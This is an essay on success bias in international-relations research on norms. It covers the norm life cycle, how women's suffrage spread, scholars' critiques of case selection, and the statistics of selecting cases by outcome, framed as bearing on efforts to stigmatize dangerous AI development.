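# Success bias in norm research: the neglect of failed and harmful norms, and what it means for stigmatizing dangerous AI development

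## What do scholars mean by a norm, and how do they say norms spread?

Scholars of international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, call moral rules among states norms. Since the 1990s they have written a great deal about how campaigners start a norm and how it then passes from one government to the next. Success bias in this field is the habit of studying norms that spread, mostly ones the researcher approves of, and neglecting those that failed, faded or did harm. Anyone who hopes to make dangerous AI development as shameful as using nuclear weapons relies on much the same precedents, and how useful those precedents are depends on how scholars chose them.

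### What counts as a norm

Scholars usually define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). The actors are mostly states. "Identity" means the kind of state a government believes it leads, so a liberal democracy may face expectations that a military dictatorship does not. A norm may hold in only one region, and it may be strong or weak.

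Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, says a norm requires a sense that something ought to happen, an actor who ought to do it, and a specific action. The members of some society must share this understanding. "American adults drink coffee in the morning" has an actor and an action, but it describes a habit because nobody shames an adult who skips the coffee. "Nobody should have to live on the streets" has moral force but names no one who must act, so Jurkovich calls it a moral principle. "Good governments ought to regulate elections to ensure they are free and fair" is a norm, because an observer can identify a government that failed to do so. Without a specified actor there is no one to shame, which Jurkovich offers as a possible reason why shaming changes behaviour in some campaigns and does little in others.

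Stigma is a mark of moral disgrace that leads others to shun or condemn an act or actor. Finnemore and Sikkink treat it as one of the signs that let an outsider recognize when somebody has broken a norm. Following a norm earns praise or, if the norm is very deeply settled, no reaction.

A norm entrepreneur is a person, organisation or state that campaigns for a new norm. The standard example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and the first Geneva Convention put the new rule into a treaty.

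Most of this work belongs to constructivism, the school of international relations that explains state behaviour by shared ideas and identities as well as by power and interest. Finnemore and Wendt (2024), in *When “Old” Constructivism Was New*, repeat the much-cited example that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones do. A theory that counted only warheads would wrongly rank Britain as the greater threat. Constructivists accept that warheads matter, but argue that how they matter depends on what each side takes the other to be. The school was marginal at the end of the Cold War but is now common. Finnemore and Wendt cite surveys of more than 1,000 scholars in which the share who described their own approach as constructivist rose from 15 percent in 2004 to 25 percent in 2017.

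### Existence, adoption and obedience

A norm can exist even if many governments have never signed up to it, and governments sign up to many norms that they do not obey. Much confusion about whether a norm has "succeeded" comes from failing to distinguish whether it exists, whether governments have signed up to it, and whether they obey it.

Researchers look for excuses and reproaches to show that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink pointed to the reasons the United States gave for keeping land mines in Korea, which it would not have needed to give without an emerging norm against mines. They deliberately kept the existence and strength of a norm separate from behaviour, because a norm could not explain obedience if that obedience were also the proof of the norm.

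Adoption is a formal act, such as a law, a ratification or a vote in an international body. Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) measured it for international organisations by collecting every policy decision taken by their main intergovernmental bodies, and graded adoption at two levels, one of which they call recognition. The norms they studied included sustainable development and the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that other states should act when a government fails to shield its own people from atrocities. Anyone can check this measure against the record, but it does not establish whether a vote reflects a norm. Jurkovich doubts that sustainable development is a norm, because it does not specify who should do what. She also argues that writing a right to health into a treaty does not automatically create a norm, even among the states that ratified it.

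Obedience to a norm is harder to show. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, in *The Power of Human Rights*, remarked that interest in norms was growing but few scholars had yet shown how international norms affect domestic politics. Even a right that exists both on paper and in practice can leave the wider aim unmet. Women may vote, for example, in a country with no women in parliament. Paxton, Hughes and Green (2006), in *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003*, therefore treated the vote, the first woman in parliament, and parliaments that were 10, 20 and 30 percent female as separate outcomes, for more than 150 countries. Some obedience is also poor evidence that a norm has any influence. A landlocked country can keep a ban on whaling without effort, whether or not its government objects to whaling.

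### The life cycle

The best-known account of how norms spread grew out of a disagreement. According to Finnemore and Wendt, Finnemore's early work focused on large social structures and beliefs that people take for granted, while Sikkink, who studied human rights activists, stressed the creative and often rule-breaking role of campaigners. Finnemore and Sikkink's joint article gave each of these a place in a sequence. A norm first emerges. After a tipping point, it "cascades" through the population of states, which finally internalize it. They argued that the actors, their motives and the way they influence one another all change from stage to stage.

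During emergence, norm entrepreneurs rely on persuasion. They name a problem and describe it so that people see it differently, which scholars call framing. Opponents of female genital cutting made little progress while they called it "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained supporters after they changed the word to "mutilation" and campaigned against violence against women. New norms always emerge among existing ones, so campaigners sometimes have to violate the standards of their day. The British suffragettes, for example, broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

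Finnemore and Sikkink thought it very hard to explain such sacrifices without empathy, altruism or commitment to an ideal. They added, though, that many campaigners act on a new understanding of their own interests and have to persuade others of it, as suffragists first had to persuade other women.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, as Dunant did. Others work inside an existing body such as the World Bank, which has money and leverage over poorer governments. But the Bank also has its own professional habits, and many of its economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. Networks of campaigners can rarely coerce a powerful state, so they have to persuade it. Finnemore and Sikkink argued that in most cases a norm must also become part of specific international rules or organisations before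 it can reach its tipping point, because written rules make clear what counts as a violation.

The tipping point comes when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that this rarely happens before about one third of all states have done so. It also depends on which states adopt the norm, because some are "critical". A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, as France and Britain were for the first Geneva Convention, or if it has unusual moral standing, as South Africa had under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree, and the ban on land mines spread without the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink called both the one-third threshold and the role of critical states tentative hypotheses. They also conceded that nobody had explained why norms tip or found a way to predict when one would. The threshold can therefore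 help describe how a norm spread, but it is of limited use to a campaigner who wants to know how close her norm is to tipping.

After the tipping point, governments begin to adopt the norm even where no domestic movement asks for it. They are now socialized into it, mainly by states that have already adopted it, international organisations and campaign networks, which praise governments that conform, censure those that do not, and sometimes add sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink gave three motives for giving in: legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Governments want legitimacy at home as well as abroad, and citizens judge their own government partly by what other countries say about it. Governments also conform to show that they belong, and leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. The evidence for conformity and esteem came largely from psychological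 research on individuals, which Finnemore and Sikkink admitted is difficult to apply to states.

Internalization is the last stage. Governments comply by habit and hardly consider the alternative, so they have little deliberate motive to identify. At this stage, norms spread largely through professions and bureaucracies, because training teaches values along with technique, and officials bring those values to the agencies that employ them. Repeated cooperation on routine matters can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Norms are most powerful at this stage, but also easiest to overlook, because nobody argues about them.

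Finnemore and Sikkink did not claim that every norm completes the course, and they noted that many never reach the tipping point.

### Women's suffrage, with numbers

Their main example was women's suffrage. They measured its spread from the Seneca Falls Convention, a women's rights meeting held in New York State in 1848. Suffrage organisations worked within single countries for decades, and an international campaign began only in 1904, with the founding of the International Women's Suffrage Association. By 1930, twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

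The first twenty adoptions took 82 years, about one every four years, and the later ones came at more than two a year. That is nearly a tenfold rise, though part of it comes from the choice of starting date. According to an essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2019), no woman anywhere could vote for a national parliament at the start of 1893. Counted from that year, the pace before 1930 was about one adoption every two years, and the later rise is still large, at between four- and fivefold.

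The causes seem to have changed along with the pace. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan 1997), the source of Finnemore and Sikkink's figures, analysed 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 and found that national political and organisational factors lost influence over the century while international links gained it. On Finnemore and Sikkink's reading, no country before 1930 had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, and afterwards countries did so without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led, ten to twenty years ahead of Britain and the United States, so the norm did not simply spread from the great powers to other countries.

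Later counts make the date of the tipping point look less firm. According to the essay on the publisher's blog, twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage before 1920, a decade earlier. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, counts more than thirty by 1930. Her list covers 177 countries and includes neighbours of Finland that the Soviet Union soon absorbed, so her thirty cannot simply replace the twenty in the older fraction. The threshold can shift by years depending on what counts as a country and whether a limited or unequal vote counts as suffrage.

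The steep part of the curve cannot show by itself that governments were responding to peer pressure. In Teele's data, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform in 28 percent of the countries that enfranchised women. An occupied country that receives women's suffrage with a new constitution adds one to the total, just like a government that gives way to the opinion of its peers. Adoptions also bunched by region and by political upheaval. Europe and North America moved quickly from 1910 and again around the end of the Second World War, Latin America and East Asia took off in the 1940s, and much of sub-Saharan Africa followed in the 1950s and 1960s as the colonial empires broke up. In the largest group of countries, where some men already had the vote and women gained it later, Teele attributes the reform to party competition combined with a strong women's movement. Politicians who feared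 for their seats extended the vote when they expected women to support them. This is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink's account of early adopters, for whom domestic politics came first, except that Teele's politicians made the decision for electoral advantage rather than on principle.

The evidence is better for the end of the life cycle. Teele reports that every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote gave it to women on the same terms, which is roughly what one would expect of a norm that people take for granted. According to the account on the Oxford University Press blog, refusing women the vote had become "a mark of backwardness" by 1963, which is stigma in the sense defined above. The stigma did not work on every country at once. Switzerland, which in 1848 had been the first country to give men a lasting general right to vote, did not give women the vote until 1971.

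### Where the model came from

Finnemore and Sikkink worked by induction, looking for what other scholars' case studies had in common. They did not draw a sample of proposed norms and follow each one to see what became of it. In their abstract, they say they "induce" their arguments and hypotheses from recent research, and they offered the results for others to test. The research they singled out dealt with the end of slavery, the end of apartheid in South Africa, prohibitions on certain weapons and the end of the Cold War, and they illustrated their own argument with women's suffrage and the laws of war. Any bias in the choice of those studies therefore carries over into the model. If scholars had mostly written about norms that succeeded, then entrepreneurs, framing and critical states are things that successful norms had in common, but failed norms may have had them too.

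## What is the charge of success bias, and how do norm scholars answer it?

Since at least 1997, critics have complained about how norm scholars choose their cases. Critics make four different complaints, often under one name: that scholars choose norms that spread, that they choose norms they like, that they overlook problems nobody ever campaigned about, and that they stop watching once governments have signed up. A study can be open to one of these complaints and not the others, so answering one often leaves the rest unanswered. For example, a book about a failed campaign for workers' rights avoids the first complaint but not the second, because most of its readers would support the cause. A book about the triumph of a racist norm avoids the second but not the first.

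### Choosing norms that spread

In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Jeffrey Legro criticized research on norms for three biases, including one toward the norm that "worked". His own study compared wartime rules that held with rules that broke down.

Legro's article appeared a year before Finnemore and Sikkink published their life cycle model. They thanked him for comments on their drafts and cited his article twice, first when they separated norms from behaviour and again for the claim that clear, specific and long-standing norms have more effect. They still looked for causes among successful norms, and described norm entrepreneurs and organisational platforms as "common in the successful creation of most new norms".

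Alan Bloomfield (2015) made the case at greater length in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, which found a "linear-progress assumption" in the early literature. Most studies examined norms that had spread, and they discussed resistance mainly where it had failed, so a reader would conclude that resistance usually fails. He compared the missing cases, in which norms stayed the same and so attracted no scholarly attention, to the dog that didn't bark. He blamed the theory as much as the choice of cases, because the field had a name and a role for people who promote new norms but none for their opponents, whom he proposed to call norm antipreneurs.

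Norm scholars have several answers to this. The simplest is that they never claimed that all norms succeed. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point, and they discussed one failure, the temperance movement against alcohol. Many of the same people organised the campaigns for temperance, for women's suffrage and against slavery. The temperance movement was powerful too, but it never won over a critical mass of states. Finnemore and Sikkink used the contrast to support an idea from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, that norms spread best across cultures if they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise legal equality.

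The temperance comparison is useful because the campaigns shared some organisers, so the organisers' skill is less likely to explain the different outcomes. But it is only one failure, and the scholars explained it after the fact. They also suggested that norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger once people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke. If so, a cause can move into the favoured category when the evidence about harm changes, and nobody could have predicted its prospects from its content at the start. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, rejected explanations based on a norm's content altogether. In his view, chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states still use.

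Finnemore and Sikkink gave a stronger answer three years later in *Taking Stock* (2001). They recalled that the discipline had denied norms any independent effect, so scholars first had to show that norms matter. *The Culture of National Security*, edited by Peter Katzenstein in 1996, took this argument to the most sceptical audience, the realists in security studies, who explain state behaviour mainly by military and economic power. Other researchers documented the effects of norms on foreign aid, slavery, piracy and the laws of war. According to Bloomfield, Matthew Hoffmann has similarly argued that early scholars treated a norm's content as fixed because this made it easier to debate with the established schools.

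For that purpose it made sense to study successes. A single well-documented case in which a norm mattered refutes the claim that norms never do. A failed norm would not have helped, because the sceptic already expected it to fail. The life cycle model, however, is meant to explain how norms spread and which ones will. Cases that prove norms can matter may be a poor guide to how often campaigns for them succeed.

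Some scholars also chose hard cases on purpose. Finnemore and Sikkink picked the laws of war because these limit what governments may do in an area they consider essential to their sovereignty. They picked women's rights partly because the new norms conflicted with strongly held domestic ones and usually served no obvious state interest. If norms have influence even there, they probably have it elsewhere. But the cases were hard only in their subject matter, since Finnemore and Sikkink already knew that the first Geneva Convention and women's suffrage had spread. A harder test would also include cases regardless of outcome, such as every serious attempt to ban a weapon over a given period, including the ones that few people remember.

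Checkel (1998), in *The Constructive Turn in International Relations Theory*, made a related criticism in a review of the Katzenstein volume and of books by Finnemore and by Audie Klotz. He accepted that constructivists had documented a real causal role for norms, but wrote that they typically failed to explain where norms come from, how they change and why their effects differ from country to country. In *Taking Stock*, Finnemore and Sikkink took the point about countries seriously, conceding that scholars who set out to prove the power of global norms tend to stress adherence and play down variation in compliance. They called the "blind spots and biases" on both sides of this debate predictable.

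By then other researchers had begun to fill the gap. A study of ten countries found that the type of regime, civil war and the presence of local human rights organisations all affected how far a government complied with human rights norms. Amy Gurowitz argued that Japan responded more readily than Germany to norms about refugees because it was less sure of its international standing. These comparisons include governments that held out, but they cover only responses to norms that were already established internationally. They can explain why Japan and Germany differed, but not why the refugee norm became established when some other proposal did not.

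### Choosing norms the researcher approves of

The complaint that scholars favor norms they approve of is easier to make but harder to measure. Bloomfield called this a "liberal bias". In his account, scholars mostly studied the spread of human rights, followed by other causes Western liberals care about, such as arms control and environmental protection. In his view, they then came to assume that enlightened Western campaigners were guiding less enlightened governments elsewhere.

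Bloomfield linked this to another fault, that target governments appear passive. His main example was the "spiral model" in *The Power of Human Rights*, which describes how repressive governments are drawn step by step into accepting human rights. In the model, a government under pressure can deny the accusations, offer contorted justifications for its conduct, make concessions, or crack down on its critics. As Bloomfield reads the model, the government never disputes what is right, and its only effective form of resistance is force. He allowed that the model may accurately describe many such processes, perhaps most, because Western states have been so dominant, and he found the volume's case studies convincing.

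Ayşe Zarakol made a sharper version of the same point in *What Made the Modern World Hang Together* (2014). She argued that in models of how norms spread, non-Western states have agency only when they misbehave. In those models, such a state accepts a norm because outsiders socialized it, but refuses one by its own decision.

Scholars can overestimate the power of international campaigners if they treat every acceptance of a norm as a response to outside pressure and count it as a success for the campaign. A government may adopt a norm because it suits the ruling party, as Teele found for many of the politicians who gave women the vote, or because its own citizens already believed in it.

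Governments pressed to adopt new norms do argue back. Bloomfield describes Payne's work on the campaign, in the 1990s and after, to write labour standards into global rules. Unions and human rights groups wanted to protect vulnerable workers in poor countries. Opponents, mainly from the developing world, replied that the North was imposing its will on the South and that the standards were disguised protectionism. They appealed to norms of their own, against imperialism and for free trade, and the campaign largely failed.

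Finnemore and Sikkink had already answered the charge that norm scholars favor norms they approve of, at least as it applies to their theory. They wrote that no norm is bad from the point of view of those who promote it. Racial superiority, the divine right of kings and imperialism were all once powerful norms because some people thought them right and others took them for granted or had no choice. They argued that slavery could not have existed as an institution if slaveholders and many other people had not believed it appropriate. The definition of a norm therefore doesn't limit the life cycle to good causes, and a campaign for an illiberal norm could go through the same stages.

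This is a good answer to the charge that constructivists confuse norms with moral progress, but it doesn't address the complaint about which norms they studied. Finnemore and Sikkink used bad norms to clarify a definition, but the norms they followed through the life cycle were women's rights and the laws of war. Their theory allows for harmful norms, but it has to be tested on some before anyone can say whether they spread in the same way.

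Finnemore and Sikkink also saw the danger of assuming progress. They reported arguments by James Lee Ray and Neta Crawford that a long-term trend toward treating outsiders as fully human helps to explain the end of slavery and colonialism, and could predict the end of war between states. They pointed out that any theory in which a norm's content determines whether it succeeds implies that history has a direction. Finnemore had stressed in earlier work that the dominant global norms contradict one another, which makes any such direction doubtful. So the founders of the field disagreed about the linear view that Bloomfield criticized.

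Early constructivists also paid less attention to appealing norms than the charge suggests. Kowert and Legro (1996) review findings by other contributors to *The Culture of National Security*. Alastair Iain Johnston described a Chinese strategic culture that favoured hard realpolitik and persisted while the country's position changed. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman found that developing countries bought similar advanced weapons, often unsuitable ones, whatever threats they faced, because such weapons had become a sign of being a modern state. Elizabeth Kier argued that the French army between the world wars settled on a defensive doctrine largely because its officers believed that short-term conscripts could not carry out an offensive. Few readers would approve of all these norms. The complaint that scholars study norms they approve of is much stronger against the literature on activist campaigns,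 which also produced the idea of the norm entrepreneur.

Mende, Heller and Reichwein (2022), in *Transcending a Western Bias*, agree that norm scholars have favoured Western norms, but they warn against overcorrecting by treating Western norms as the bad ones. Governments that wish to ignore human rights or democracy can dismiss them as Western, and scholars who overcorrect can end up helping those governments.

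### Missing issues that never became campaigns

Even a complete list of campaigns, including every failure, would leave out the problems that no one took up. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, studies how advocacy networks set their agendas, the subject of her 2014 book *'Lost' Causes*. A grievance may never become a proposed norm because the organisations that could have promoted it chose other issues, or because nobody with influence noticed it.

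Researchers usually find norms by looking for excuses and reproaches. These cases are almost invisible to them because there are no excuses or reproaches where nobody has raised an issue. Researchers can find strong norms, weak norms and, with some effort, abandoned norms this way, but not norms that nobody proposed.

Starting from norms already in force has a similar effect. Kowert and Legro noted that the essays in the Katzenstein volume focused heavily on what norms do and rarely addressed where they come from. They described the sources of norms as "ill-defined, incompletely theorized, and understudied". It is legitimate to start with the taboo on chemical weapons and ask how it affects governments, but such a study leaves out every norm that never came into force.

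Finnemore and Sikkink gave an example of a missing issue from their own profession. *International Organization*, the leading journal that published their article, had carried only one piece on gender or women in its first fifty years. They suspected that a norm was so deeply settled that authors did not think to write on the topic. The editors may not have rejected anything, so a historian who searched the journal's rejection letters for bias might have found none.

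The standard replies, which point to failed norms and hard cases, do little to answer this complaint, because someone had to propose those norms and raise those cases first. This is probably the hardest of the four complaints to remedy. A researcher would need an independent list of problems, such as the harms that victims or doctors report, and would then have to check which of them became the subject of a campaign.

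### Ending the story at adoption

The remaining complaint is that scholars neglect what happens after a norm has spread. In a 2012 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, Carpenter wrote that constructivists had paid much less attention to how norms die than to how they are born, and that the norm life cycle stops at internalization. She included herself in the criticism, saying she had been so absorbed in how norms emerge that she had given little thought to how they fall apart.

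Her post was about Ryder McKeown's article *Norm Regress* (2009), which contains the best-known phrase in the debate, "nice norm bias". McKeown meant the literature's failure to consider that so-called internalized norms can be reversed, which is a narrower complaint than the one about approval. His example was the prohibition of torture in the United States after September 2001. That norm is approved of and, by most accounts, successful, so studying it would not correct a bias toward nice norms in the everyday sense. Carpenter thought the argument was important but the evidence was thin, partly because McKeown had no good measure of how other governments had reacted.

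The life cycle leaves slightly more room for a settled norm to be replaced than Carpenter's summary suggests. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that a settled norm may become the standard that new norms have to compete against, so it could presumably lose to one of them. But they did not describe such a loss as a stage in the cycle, or explain who would bring it about or how.

It would have been easy to add one, because success and failure are often the same event seen from two sides. Carpenter mentions Patrick Cottrell's observation that new norms usually arise by replacing old ones. A history by Wayne Sandholtz, which Bloomfield discusses, gives an example. For centuries European armies assumed that a conqueror could carry off works of art, and Napoleon's France did so on a large scale. After his defeat in 1815 the victors disagreed about whether to plunder France in turn, and Britain, which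 had never been plundered, argued successfully that they should not. A series of treaties then strengthened the rule against plunder. The Nazis broke it all over Europe, and in 1945 the Western allies upheld it against Soviet demands to plunder Germany. A historian could describe this as the rise of one norm or the end of another that had lasted far longer, but most norm scholars have written about the rise.

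### How much of the charge still holds

Bloomfield's article is evidence that the charge had become less true by 2015. Besides Payne and Sandholtz, he discusses Antje Wiener and Amitav Acharya. Wiener argued from 2004 that the supposed followers of a norm contest it and change its content. Acharya's research on South East Asia covers several outcomes. The region's governments adapted a new norm of cooperative security in the 1990s to suit their existing habits. Another norm would have had them press one another on human rights, but they put so little of it into practice that it hardly counted as adopted. A norm of collective defence had failed to spread there at all during the Cold War.

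Bloomfield thought that these scholars still left gaps. In Wiener's model, an argument over a norm always seems to end in something new, but determined opponents sometimes prevent any change. Acharya never specified when a norm will be adapted rather than rejected. These are criticisms of theory, though, and some documented cases of failed norms were available in 2015.

Later reviews differ mostly in emphasis. Madokoro and Akahoshi (2017) set out to go beyond the life cycle model in a Japanese review, but they still described most constructivist research of the previous thirty years as trying to explain how norms influence actors and how actors create and spread them. Mende and colleagues (2022) wrote that researchers in most studies had agreed on which norms are good and had seen norms as developing in a straight line. They also identified three changes in the field. Researchers now treat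 norms as open to constant renegotiation, which has led some to study norm regress. More of them write about people and governments in the global South who promote their own norms. Several have examined how Western governments pursue illiberal norms, especially in the fight against terrorism after 2001.

This progress addresses the four complaints unevenly. Scholars now recognize the bias toward approved norms and the habit of ending the analysis at adoption as problems, and a growing body of work addresses each. Some studies examine proposals that were never adopted, but none of the three changes is mainly about such proposals, and none covers issues that never became campaigns.

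These reviews don't show how large the remaining imbalance is, because they all use some version of "most" and none gives a figure. A proper count would cover the main journals over a fixed period and record whether the norm in each study spread, stalled, was reversed or was never proposed, and ideally whether the researcher welcomed the outcome. Even that would miss some failures, because a scholar writing about a collapsed treaty conference may not think of the work as research on norms.

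The newer studies also don't correct older conclusions. For example, the life cycle's tentative threshold of one third of all states is still based on norms that had crossed it.

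## Why can successful cases alone not show what makes norms succeed?

To explain why norms spread, Finnemore and Sikkink looked mainly at norms that had spread. Methodologists call this selecting on the outcome, or choosing cases because they had the result the researcher wants to explain.

### Half the information

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explained the problem to political scientists who compare countries. Someone who wants to know why two countries grew quickly will look for features they share. This gives her only half the information she needs, because countries that grew slowly may have the same features.

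Geddes took her main example from research on economic growth. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept workers under control, and many scholars had concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country grow. She scored labour repression in each developing country from 1 (free unions and fairly common strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled by the government, or severe violence against workers), then compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries, differences in repression statistically accounted for 56 percent of the differences in growth. In a much wider set of developing countries, they accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything.

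The East Asia specialists chose their cases by region, which was nearly the same as choosing them for fast growth, because average growth there was 5.2 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa. A norm scholar who takes her cases from a list of treaties in force makes the same mistake.

Geddes argued that the evidence that repression affects growth had come from the choice of countries. She did not claim to have shown that repression has no effect. Her comparison used only two variables, and she allowed that a real effect might appear once a researcher took other causes into account.

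### An invented example with 200 norms

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that campaigners and governments proposed 200 norms and 20 of them spread. Strong norm entrepreneurs backed 18 of those 20, so a scholar who studies only the successes will find that 90 percent of them had strong entrepreneurs.

A campaigner deciding whether to build a strong organisation instead needs to know what share of norms with strong entrepreneurs spread, and whether that share is higher than for norms without them. The answer depends on how many of the 180 failures also had strong entrepreneurs.

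| Failures with strong entrepreneurs | Success rate with strong entrepreneurs | Success rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 180 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 2 of 164 (about 1%) |
| 162 of 180 | 18 of 180 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 178 of 180 | 18 of 196 (about 9%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

If only 18 failures had strong entrepreneurs, norms with them were about forty times as likely to spread as norms without them. If 162 failures had them, the success rate was the same with or without them. If 178 did, norms with strong entrepreneurs were much less likely to spread than the few without. The 20 successes are the same in every row, so the scholar cannot learn which row is correct by studying them further.

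Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, shows what is missing:

P(spread | strong) = P(strong | spread) × P(spread) / P(strong)

Studying successes gives the first term on the right, 0.9. The second term, P(spread), is the base rate, or the share of all comparable attempts that succeeded, which is 0.1 here. The last term is the share of all 200 proposals that had strong entrepreneurs, which is 0.18, 0.90 or 0.98 depending on the row. Calculating the second and last terms requires counting the failures.

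Even the full table would show only a correlation. If both success rates are 10 percent, strong entrepreneurs may still have helped. Campaigners tend to be needed where governments resist, while a norm that most governments already want may spread with little campaigning. Strong entrepreneurs could therefore improve the chances of every difficult cause they took up, and the two rates could still be equal. To find out whether they helped, a researcher would have to compare norms that faced similar resistance.

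### Which way the error runs

Selecting cases by their outcome can lead norm researchers to either overestimate or underestimate the power of campaigners. Critics usually say that this success bias leads to overestimates.

*Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of *Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba, 1994), describes a business student who wants to know how much accounting courses will add to his starting salary. Among all graduates, starting salaries are about $10,000 higher for each course taken. The student looks only at graduates who started on at least $100,000, and finds a gain of about $5,000 per course. The graduates in his sample who took few courses must have had some other advantage to earn so much, so the courses seem to matter less than they do. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) gives a similar example, in which the estimated effect falls from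 0.77 to 0.18 after the researcher drops the cases with low outcomes.

For the same reason, a scholar who compared norms that spread quickly with norms that spread slowly could underrate the effect of campaigning. A norm that spread at all despite a weak campaign probably had other help, such as the backing of a great power.

Most research on the norm life cycle looked for what successful norms had in common, a method that can exaggerate the importance of the shared features. Some scholars used the same reasoning to credit labour repression with economic growth, but labour repression turned out to be just as common in countries that grew slowly.

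Researchers are also likely to exaggerate the effect of campaigns if campaigns work better for some norms than for others. King and colleagues imagine a study of whether poverty causes political violence in Latin America. If the link is stronger in countries with a recent history of violence, a researcher who visits only those countries will overestimate it for the region. If Finnemore and Sikkink were right that norms against bodily harm spread especially well, a literature mostly about such norms will make campaigns for other causes look more promising than they are.

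### What successes can show

King and colleagues wrote that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it, unless the researcher also considers other outcomes. Collier and Mahoney thought this too sweeping, because studies of a single outcome can rule out some explanations and suggest new ones. When little is known about a subject, studying one or two cases closely may be more useful than comparing many superficially. Geddes also thought such studies were ideal for working out how an event came about and for developing hypotheses, but she denied that they could be used to test those hypotheses.

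Successes alone can test whether a condition is necessary. If no norm can spread without a strong entrepreneur, every norm that spread must have had one, so testing this claim doesn't require failed cases. The claim is false in the invented example, because two of the 20 successes had no strong entrepreneur. Women's suffrage is a real example. If countries adopted it after 1930 without strong pressure at home, as Finnemore and Sikkink believed, such pressure was no longer necessary by then.

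If all 20 successes had had strong entrepreneurs, the claim would have survived, though with some doubt. If one in ten of a much larger group of successes had no strong entrepreneur, a random sample of 20 would miss every exception about 12 percent of the time.

A necessary condition can also be trivial. Every norm that became a treaty had someone who could draft a text, but so did many norms that failed. A campaigner who learns that strong leadership is necessary knows not to try without it, but not whether her chance of success with it is one in two or one in a hundred.

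Norm scholars more often rely on process tracing, which uses minutes, letters and interviews to follow the steps that led to a decision in one case. Mahoney (2012) says it answers the question "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?" Suppose the archives show that a foreign minister opposed a weapons ban, met campaigners who brought new evidence of injuries, repeated that evidence to her cabinet and changed her country's vote. That would be good reason to think the campaign mattered in that country.

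However, the minister's story is compatible with all three rows of the table. Many other ministers may have heard similar evidence without changing their position. Collier and Mahoney concluded that close study within a case cannot correct selection bias. A case that entered the sample through unusual circumstances is still unusual after the researcher has learned more about it.

Process tracing also relies on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers with few cases and many possible causes have to rely on such judgements. Saying that the campaigners changed the minister's mind implies that she would have kept opposing the ban without them. One of the better ways to check this is to look at similar ministers whom nobody lobbied, which again means comparing cases. Process tracing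 is just as useful within a failed campaign, where it can show how far the campaigners got and who stopped them.

The defence from hard cases is that a success where failure seemed likely is stronger evidence than an easy one. This is valid but incomplete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit on how armies may fight has a 2 percent chance of spreading if campaigners have no influence and a 20 percent chance if they do. Its spread is then ten times as likely if campaigners matter. For a norm that suits most governments anyway, the two chances might be 80 and 90 percent, so its success would hardly favour either view.

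This reasoning assumes that the scholar did not pick the case for its surprising ending. If each of fifty such proposals had an independent 2 percent chance of spreading without any help from campaigners, the chance that at least one would spread would be about 64 percent. A scholar who looks for a surprising success will therefore probably find one, even if campaigners have no influence. She can guard against this by identifying the hard cases before she knows how they ended, or by reporting how many similar proposals failed.

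Scholars know of failures they do not study in detail. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, note that such background cases often play a key role in an analysis. The temperance movement has this role in Finnemore and Sikkink's article. But background cases are open to the same bias as any others. It is easy to remember the failed campaigns that were badly run and forget the ones that did everything right. King and colleagues criticized Michael Porter's study of ten competitive economies partly because of this risk of bias. Porter said he had many examples of unsuccessful countries, but he presented them as selected anecdotes and did not study them with the methods he used on his ten.

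### Which failures to compare

A negative case is a failure that belongs in the comparison. The United States had no social revolution in 1900, but we can learn little from this about what causes revolutions, because the conditions for one were absent. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, therefore advise researchers to use only negative cases in which the outcome was possible.

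For norms, this rules out proposals that had no chance of success whatever campaigners did. For example, women could not win the vote in a country that held no elections, so the fact that they didn't have it is not evidence of how strong the country's suffrage movement was.

Including impossible cases can make a factor seem to matter when it doesn't. In the row of the table where both success rates are 10 percent, suppose a researcher adds 800 proposals that could never have spread, none of which had a strong entrepreneur. The success rate without strong entrepreneurs drops from 2 in 20 to 2 in 820, or about 0.2 percent, while the rate with them stays at 10 percent. Strong entrepreneurs now seem to multiply the chance of success by about forty, although the results for proposals that could have spread are the same as before.

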